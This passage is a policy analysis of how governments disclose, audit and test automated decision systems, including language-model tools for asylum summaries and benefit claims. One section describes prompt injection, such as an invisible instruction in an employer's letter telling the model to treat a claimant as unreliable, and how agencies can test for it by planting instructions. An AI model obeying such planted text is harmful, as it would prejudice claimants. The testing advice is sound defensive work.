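Even then, the Act will not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, because its definition of AI excludes it, though such software can also harm claimants. The Act probably would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging or the Australian benefit cancellations. Canada's directive covers both rule-based systems and trained models, which is the better choice because a claimant loses the same money whichever kind of system makes the mistake.

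In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget set minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to test these systems, assess their impact, arrange monitoring and human oversight, and give people a way to appeal. They had to stop using any system that did not comply. But each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement, although the agency must report the waiver.

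The memorandum replaced one that the previous administration had issued a year earlier. Connecticut put its duties into a statute, which is harder to replace. The 2023 law requires an annual public inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use. Since February 2024, agencies have also had to assess whether a system would discriminate unlawfully before deploying it.

### What the registers leave out

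An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems that government bodies use. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 organisations, although the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Das and colleagues read every entry and found that about 86 per cent of the systems were for government employees, often for tasks such as translation, search and summarising documents. Nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Entries rarely explained how agencies trained their staff to use a system, and many did not mention that it could make mistakes.

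The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, ranks possible matches to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. But its entry omits how officers interpret a flag and whether they must act on it. A traveller would need this information to contest a search.

Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications, does not appear in the register under that name, possibly because the department has long maintained that it does not use AI. An applicant who has read about Chinook in the news and searches the register for it will find nothing.

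Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". They studied the entries and not the systems themselves, so they can show only that agencies did not publish these details. Some agencies may have good but unpublished training or error figures. Some omissions are also understandable, because 44 per cent of the systems were still in development.

A full record under the United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard describes how a tool works, what data it uses, how people oversee it and what risks the agency has identified. The government made these records compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but through policy rather than law. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025. Departments have published more since, some very late. For example,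 the benefits department's record for the model that scores requests for Universal Credit advances dates from 2025, four years after the model came into use.

Parliament has few other chances to examine such a tool. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it, so the department needs no new legislation when it changes the software. When an MP asked about the department's AI models in 2026, it gave no figures. Parliament can reject ministers' regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, but it cannot normally amend them.

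### Australia's present and promised duties

Australia's freedom of information law has for years required federal agencies to publish the rules and practices they use when making decisions about the public. If an agency fails to publish a rule, it may not use that rule to disadvantage someone who could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing the rule.

In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of the 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and none had published a policy on it.

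Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article on the website of an independent MP, states that at least 23 agencies were using automated decisions, but OAIC established only that they were allowed to. OAIC looked for evidence of use in outside sources such as news articles and did not ask the agencies themselves. Its summary reports such evidence for two agencies that had not disclosed any use, while its detailed results list three. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other agencies that disclosed no use were using automated decisions.

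One regulator published a statement that it did not use AI in its decisions without human oversight. The OAIC then found that the regulator's online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may have been true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI, but a reader could easily have concluded that people made all the decisions.

From 10 December 2026, organisations will also have to describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, this can include ordinary software and cases where a person makes the final decision. The duty should close the gap that the fee calculator exposed, at least where personal information is involved. But claimants will still have to look for the policy, because organisations won't be required by this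 duty to include the information in refusal letters.

The government made a larger promise when it accepted the Robodebt royal commission's July 2023 recommendations for a legal framework and an audit body. It consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and received 41 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). Only 20 people answered the accompanying survey, too few to represent the public. Eighteen considered a right to ask for a review very important. Eleven thought agencies should be able to adapt the rules to their own needs, which would make the framework harder to keep consistent.

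In March 2026 the federal drafting office, OPC, told agencies to consult the Attorney-General's Department before seeking legal authority to automate decisions. Agencies should also seek the department's advice if a computer might exercise discretion, and expect Senate committees to question such a power. OPC expects bills to include safeguards but does not list them. Its guidance is not official policy and does not affect laws already in force. The disability support bill, from the same year, would let computers exercise discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner quoted by iTnews, warned that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review.

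On 20 July 2026, three years after the royal commission reported, the Australian Government announced that it would "develop a framework to better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies. Its *AI Consumer safety priorities* describes the plan in one sentence and gives no timetable.

Chaney introduced a bill of her own on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a tracker of parliamentary business, it would:

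- require agencies to assess the risks before automating significant decisions, and to explain those decisions to the people affected;
- generally prohibit the automation of discretionary judgments;
- require that a person can override high-risk systems;
- create a public register, and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit the systems.

The Ombudsman's audits are probably the most valuable part, because an outside audit could have prevented the benefit cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework. Another prohibition might not have prevented them, since they were already unlawful.

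OPAX records no progress on the bill since the day Chaney introduced it. Four of her five other bills that OPAX lists have lapsed without passing, which is common for bills from members outside the government. The bill could still influence the government's framework, particularly because a new parliamentary committee on AI began work in August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

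### New York City's compulsory bias audits

The best-known trial of compulsory bias audits is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers employers and employment agencies rather than public benefits. Since July 2023, an employer in the city may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

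The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the tool. The ratio does not show whether the tool chose the right people, so it would be a weak test for a fraud score, where the main harm comes from wrongly flagging someone.

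For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, but they may also have used no such tool or decided that theirs was not covered. The city's rules apply only to a tool that replaces human judgment, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule the others, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies, and the Australian websites present the same problem.

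The city enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. Candidates who receive no notice do not know that a tool rejected them, so they are unlikely to complain. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

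A similar law for public agencies should be easier to enforce, because an audit office can compile its own list of tools from budgets and contracts. The law would need to set a pass mark, and someone other than the agency would have to decide which tools the law covers.

### What suppliers disclose

Agencies buy much of their software, so they can often disclose only what the supplier has told them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, asks suppliers to complete a "FactSheet" of 23 open-ended questions, including ones about the system's purpose, training data and performance. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them.

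Suppliers were best at describing what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets earned the top score on that question. On training data, 22 earned the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. Another FactSheet claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what the questions were. No supplier reported results on a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products.

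The interviews help explain these answers. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable catalogue, and suppliers treat them partly as advertisements and worry that competitors will read them. Some buyers do not want the details either. One city finance specialist cared only about how the product solved the problem. An official at another agency received franker answers once the supplier trusted that the questions were not a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore suggest using the FactSheet to start a conversation and judging the product by tests or outside evaluation.

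That is sensible advice, but an agency loses most of its bargaining power once it signs the contract, so it should first ask its follow-up questions and test the product on cases the agency has held back. If a supplier claims 90 per cent accuracy and the program gets 140 of 200 local cases right, or 70 per cent, the agency has learned more than it could have from the 23 answers.

### Auditors who can look inside

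The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, has the legal power to examine systems itself. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it checked nine systems against basic requirements, including clear responsibility, data quality, privacy and security. Only three met them all. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crimes are likely to occur. Two other bodies had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with the supplier who was responsible for what. The court did not choose the nine systems at random, so the two-thirds failure rate cannot be applied to Dutch government algorithms in general.

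In October 2024 the court followed this with a survey of AI across central government. It counted 433 systems at 70 organisations, some of them still experiments. Only 5 per cent were in the public algorithm register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. Readers of the register could not have known how many systems were missing from it, but the court could find out because it had the power to require answers from every organisation.

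Australia's Ombudsman used similar powers to investigate the aged-care tool whose funding classifications assessors could not override. The health department was one of the four agencies that OAIC had credited with disclosing their automation. A year later, the Ombudsman called the department's tool a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). An agency can evidently meet a basic duty of disclosure without the people it assesses knowing how it reached their result.

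The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with either of the royal commission's recommendations on automation. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm. But the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Ombudsman did not test whether the classifications were clinically correct, so nobody yet knows how many older people received the wrong funding. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* lists the wider assessment system only as a potential audit.

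### Which duties changed or stopped a system?

Outside investigation has the clearest record. The health department published information about its classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report came out, although the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce results. The government also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and has commissioned an independent review of the tool. These steps cannot be credited to the Ombudsman alone, because complaints and a revolt in the Senate had added to the pressure. The response was also limited, as the department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation that assessors be able to replace any clinically inappropriate result.

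Rotterdam's own audit office warned in 2021 that the city's welfare fraud model could produce biased results, and the city put the model on hold that year. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after a live pilot produced results that officials could not dismiss. In both cities, someone had examined the model and reported a specific problem.

There is much less evidence that questionnaires and registers stop systems, partly because their successes are hard to see. An official who completes an impact assessment, discovers that a plan is unlawful and drops it will have no system to register. Governments could make these cases visible by publishing how many assessments led an agency to change or abandon a plan. Without such figures, a ministry may not know whether the forms made any difference, even if its agencies completed every one.

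### Does the paperwork delay useful tools?

Delay can harm people. ANAO reports that about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged-care assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days. If a new program could shorten each wait by five days, withholding it would leave them waiting about 566,000 more days in total.

Filling in the form is unlikely to cause much of the delay. Canada's assessment has 106 questions, and if each took half an hour, one person could finish in under two weeks. Testing, legal advice and expert review take longer, but they are the steps that find faults, and skipping them may only postpone the delay. The Australian health department did plenty of testing but apparently didn't test the final version enough, and it now faces an independent review and a new process for disputed results.

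The objection is much stronger for low-risk tools. Most systems in Canada's register are for internal use, and fully assessing every translation program would take up time that staff could spend assessing a fraud score. Canada's impact levels and the American "high-impact" category are both meant to avoid this. Chaney (2026), in *Automated Decision-Making in Government*, likewise promises "minimal, risk-based compliance requirements". Sorting systems by risk saves work only if agencies rate them honestly, so an outside auditor should check a sample of those rated low-risk.

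Europe's postponement gives agencies more time to prepare and spares them from working to technical standards that are still in draft. It also makes people wait 16 months longer for protections that legislators had already agreed they needed. Public bodies can assess a system's effects, keep its logs and publish a description of it before the deadline.

Governments could also reduce the work by asking for the same information only once. An Australian agency may soon have to describe its automation in its freedom of information pages, its AI transparency statement, its privacy policy and, if Chaney's bill passes, a public register. One well-kept record could supply all four and give claimants a single place to look.

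## What changes when a language model reads the file or drafts the decision?

The United Kingdom's algorithm register has no entry for two language-model tools that the Home Office, its interior ministry, uses on asylum claims. The courts service and the prosecution service have registered their summarising tools, and the Home Office says it is completing its records "retrospectively", according to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026). Even so, the asylum tools are probably the best-documented use of language models in official decisions, because the Home Office evaluated them before live use and campaigners have since obtained results from that use.

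One tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in an applicant's country. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, identifies the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the Home Office accesses through Microsoft. A third company, Methods Analytics, helped develop the tools, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*. An error in a summary could therefore originate with the Home Office or any of the three companies.

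### What the asylum trials measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that, in pilots in 2024, officials with AI summaries spent an average of 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript than a comparison group, a saving of 32 per cent. Officials with an AI search tool spent 37 fewer minutes per case looking for policy information. Quality reviewers upheld similar shares of decisions made with and without the tools. But officials logged their own times, and each phase of the summary trial had only 15 people in its comparison group.

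Specialists also checked every summary before officials saw it, and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The finding about decision quality therefore covers only summaries that passed this check. The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026 without the check, so the pilot cannot show how a wrong summary affects their decisions.

Between April and July, specialists sampled 203 summaries from live use, and 22 per cent failed the first review. Of the 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed, or 15 per cent of the whole sample, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. These rates are not directly comparable with the pilot's 9 per cent, because the standard changed. According to Illingworth, a summary now fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly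 on factual consistency. Reviewers also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail for a bad score on this. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary.

Open Rights Group objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3 per cent of an estimated 70,000 cases. But a sample of 203 is large enough for a rough estimate if the specialists chose it at random. A failure rate of 15 per cent in the sample would then suggest a true rate of about 10 to 20 per cent. If every case had a summary, officials would have received 7,000 to 14,000 unfit summaries in four months. The search tool has no equivalent checks, and a minister confirmed in August that its testing had stopped.

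The Home Office's main safeguard is that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, as a minister told Parliament in April 2026 in an answer published by Parallel Parliament. Illingworth replies that the tool saves time only insofar as officials read the summary instead of the transcript. This is slightly overstated, because a summary could help an official reread a familiar transcript faster, and some users called it a useful refresher. But anyone who reads every page properly will probably save less than 23 minutes. The Home Office could find out by recording how long officials keep each transcript open.

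Faster reading has not led to faster asylum decisions so far. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than a year earlier, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 per cent. Staffing or the mix of claims could explain this, so the figures do not show that the tools slowed decisions. The borders inspector, who had already found that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied", is considering an investigation into the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

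### Medical claims and questions from the public

Other agencies have published less. The UK justice ministry forecasts that its AI tools will save "thousands of days" of staff time, according to Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026). The US Social Security Administration is improving a program that analyses the language of medical records in disability claims, under a plan described in the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. In July 2026, a member of Congress told officials that some employees at the US veterans' department say claims software produces incorrect information, according to Robles's *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (2026).

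In January 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, began requiring advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states. Private companies review the requests. The government invited them to use AI and machine learning, which may or may not include language models. A clinician must review every refusal, but the companies earn a share of the savings when Medicare does not pay.

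By 6 February, one company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, although it was supposed to issue decisions within three days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports that the regulator also questioned another company's pattern of refusals and its blank or incomplete letters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which sued for the records, says they show widespread delays and reports of patient harm (Cohen (2026), *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). The regulator's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care, but they show that an agency should test the whole process, including the decision letters, because a quick review does not help a patient who never hears the result.

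Chatbots that answer the public can mislead people before they apply for anything. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes a nonprofit's test of seven commercial chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October, 14 per cent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit got comparable results on the website.

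An agency can limit its own chatbot to current official pages, which should prevent many such errors. It should still test the chatbot on questions with known answers, especially in the week after a rule changes. It should also store each conversation, so that a claimant who missed a deadline because of a wrong answer can prove it.

### Different answers to the same question

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew 500 questions from real disputes and asked leading models which party should win. The models sometimes named a different party when given the identical question again, even with their temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Newer models may be more consistent, but the tested models included GPT-4o, the model used in the asylum tools.

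An agency can measure how much a model's output varies by running the same closed files through it many times. Suppose a model leaves a key fact out of one claimant's summary in 10 per cent of runs. A tester who runs the file once will probably see nothing wrong. Ten runs have a 65 per cent chance of revealing the omission, and 22 runs have a 90 per cent chance.

### New versions and hidden instructions

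Results from one version of a model may not hold for the next. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, tests models on 6,000 questions. For the questions a model does not answer correctly, the firm calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this rate had fallen from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In November, it reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October figures were 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

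Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 400, the first answers 59 per cent wrongly and the second 4 per cent, and each declines to answer the rest. The first therefore gives 236 wrong answers and the second gives 16. The second is much safer for an agency because staff can look up the answer when the model declines to give one.

These questions test a model's memory, but a summarising tool is given the file. A test called GDP.pdf is closer to summarising a file, because models have to combine evidence from long professional documents. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best model met every marking criterion on only 33.2 per cent of tasks. This is a strict measure. With about 13 criteria per document, a model that met each one 92 per cent of the time would meet all of them on only about a third of the documents. But in an asylum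 claim, one missing fact may change the result.

Agencies should run their own tests rather than rely on suppliers' figures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent within hours on launch day. OpenAI said the revised numbers were its best estimate of the performance users would get. An agency should contract for a named version, keep a set of closed files with an agreed list of key facts for each, and test any new version on them before accepting it. It should not keep an old version forever, though. GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, and asylum applicants might well get better summaries from a newer one.

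The agency's instructions to the model, or prompt, need the same treatment. If the prompt for a caseworker's tool includes "summarise the interview and note any inconsistencies", doubts about the applicant's honesty may appear on the first page of every summary. The agency has in effect adopted a rule about what officials should think about first. Prompts can also affect outcomes directly. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, collected 432,000 simulated jury decisions from 20 models and found that the ideology the prompt gave the juror strongly affected how severe the verdict was.

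The Home Office has refused to release its prompts, but it could still show them to an auditor or a tribunal. Whenever any agency changes the wording of its prompts, it should run its closed files through both the old and new versions.

### Changing one fact

A paired-file test applies metamorphic testing to a language model by changing a fact that the model should ignore. In *MIRAGE*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) designed such tests for tasks including loan applications and summaries of refugee claims. They wrote files in which the evidence could support either outcome, then made copies of each that differed only in one phrase about the person's identity.

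Suppose an agency wants a model to advise whether claimants had a reasonable excuse for missing an appointment. The agency takes 500 closed files that officials found difficult and makes two copies of each, one describing the claimant as born locally and the other as born abroad. The model might produce these results.

| | Born abroad: excuse accepted | Born abroad: excuse rejected |
|---|---|---|
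| **Born locally: excuse accepted** | 260 | 45 |
| **Born locally: excuse rejected** | 25 | 170 |

The model accepted 305 excuses from claimants described as local (61 per cent) and 285 from those described as foreign-born (57 per cent). It treated both copies alike in 430 pairs, so the evidence of bias comes from the other 70. In 45 of those it accepted only the local claimant's excuse, and in 25 only the foreign-born claimant's. If birthplace made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

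The agency also needs to know how often the model changes its answer when the file stays the same. Suppose it runs two identical copies of each file and gets different answers in 60 of the 500 pairs, split 31 to 29. Most of the 70 changes in the first test then probably came from ordinary variation between runs. Mohammad and Sheikh's main measure averages the size of each difference and ignores its direction, so it would give 14 percentage points for the first test and 12 for the identical files, where bias is impossible. Agencies should use the version they also report that keeps the direction, which would give 4 points for the first test and almost none for the second.

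The 4-point gap comes from difficult files, so the gap across all claims would probably be smaller. The tester also has to choose a fact that the law treats as irrelevant. Mohammad and Sheikh change the applicant's religion in refugee claims, but religion may be the reason for the persecution, in which case the model should respond to it.

A summary can disadvantage someone without recommending a decision, for example by putting the weakest part of their claim first. To test for this, the agency could give different versions of the summary to different officials and compare the decisions they would make.

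### Reasons, sources and planted text

A model's explanation of a result is not a reliable guide to how it reached that result. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) tested older GPT models by having them choose between immigration applicants and then interviewing the models. The models answered that gender should not influence such decisions, but their choices slightly favored women. Their choices also varied with applicants' country of origin, which they described as less important than education or skills.

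People can also give reasons that differ from their real ones, but with a model the agency can rerun the case. If a draft letter refuses benefit because the claimant's earnings were too high, a tester can lower only the earnings in a copy of the file and run the model again. If it still drafts a refusal, the stated reason was not the real one, or at least not the whole of it.

A draft may also cite a judgment that does not exist. A program can check whether each cited source exists and contains the quoted words, but a person has to check whether the source supports the point and is still in force. To keep the pilot simple, the designers of the Home Office's summary tool left out references to the transcript, which made even the first check difficult.

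Checking a summary against its sources catches facts that the model invented, but not facts that it left out. To find omissions, someone has to list the important facts in the transcript and look for each in the summary. The applicant could do this best, since she knows what she said, but the Home Office does not tell applicants that it has used AI on their claims, and they do not see the summaries. Electronic Immigration Network reports a legal opinion, commissioned by Open Rights Group, that the tools create new text for the decision-maker rather than just organising the evidence. If so, there is a strong case for letting applicants correct that text, as they can already correct the interview record.

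Text in the file can also steer the model, like the hidden request for a maximum score in a grant proposal. In benefit cases, someone other than the claimant may write that text. For example, an employer disputing a claim could attach a letter with an invisible instruction to treat the claimant's account as unreliable.

An agency can test whether instructions in a file change the model's output by planting some in copies of closed files and comparing the results with those for the originals. It can put some in plain sight and others in white text, footnotes, scanned images or another language. If none of 100 planted instructions works, the true success rate for similar ones could still be about 3 per cent, and people will invent new kinds. The agency should therefore not approve or refuse any claim on the model's output alone.

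### Deciding cases or writing the program

An agency can have a language model decide each case, or have it help write a fixed program that decides cases after lawyers and testers have checked it. The second design uses the model's ability to turn law into code without involving it in individual claims.

| | Model decides each case | Model helps write a fixed program |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rule is | Partly in the prompt, partly in a trained model that nobody can read | In code that people can compare with the statute |
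| Same file run twice | May get different answers | Gets the same answer |
| Typical errors | Scattered, with no obvious pattern | Repeated in every similar case |
| Repair | Recheck cases one by one | Correct the code and recalculate the affected cases |
| Facts nobody anticipated | May affect the result, for better or worse | Have no effect unless the program refers the case to a person |

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 2,000 wrong, whether it uses a language model or a fixed program. If the model's mistakes were scattered, the agency might have to reread every file to find them. If the program's mistakes all came from wrongly counting holiday pay, the agency could find everyone with holiday pay and recalculate their benefits in an afternoon. A fixed program's mistakes can also be enormous, as Robodebt showed, so the program is safer only if someone with legal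 authority has read the rule and testers have tried to break it.

A fixed program is the better choice for calculating benefits and taxes, checking age or residence conditions and counting days to a deadline. These questions each have one correct answer in law, and using a model to work it out each time adds a risk of error with no advantage. Models are more useful where the evidence is in ordinary language. A model could find the earnings figure on our claimant's payslip and point to the line it came from. She or an official would confirm the figure, and the program would calculate her $500.

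A fixed program cannot respond to circumstances that nobody wrote into its rules. It might accept illness, a funeral or a cancelled train as an excuse for a missed appointment, but penalise a claimant who was driving her neighbour to hospital. A language model could read her explanation and recognise that it resembles the accepted excuses. That is a good reason to let a model alert an official to her case, but it does not show that the model should decide it.

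In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, as law students had done, whereas those details influenced the judges. Most of the other models that Posner and Saran tried behaved like GPT-4o.

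Sympathy was legally irrelevant in that case, so the model applied the law more accurately than the judges. But under a statute that says an official "may" cancel a payment, hardship can be what the official has to consider. The experiment does not show whether a model would weigh hardship well, and Posner and Saran accept that it leaves open whether the model was the better judge. A model could make these decisions more consistently than a group of officials, but a single line in its prompt could make all of them harsher on the same day. Until an agency has evidence that a model can exercise a particular discretion well, its program should stop where the statute says "may" and send the file to a person who has time to read it.
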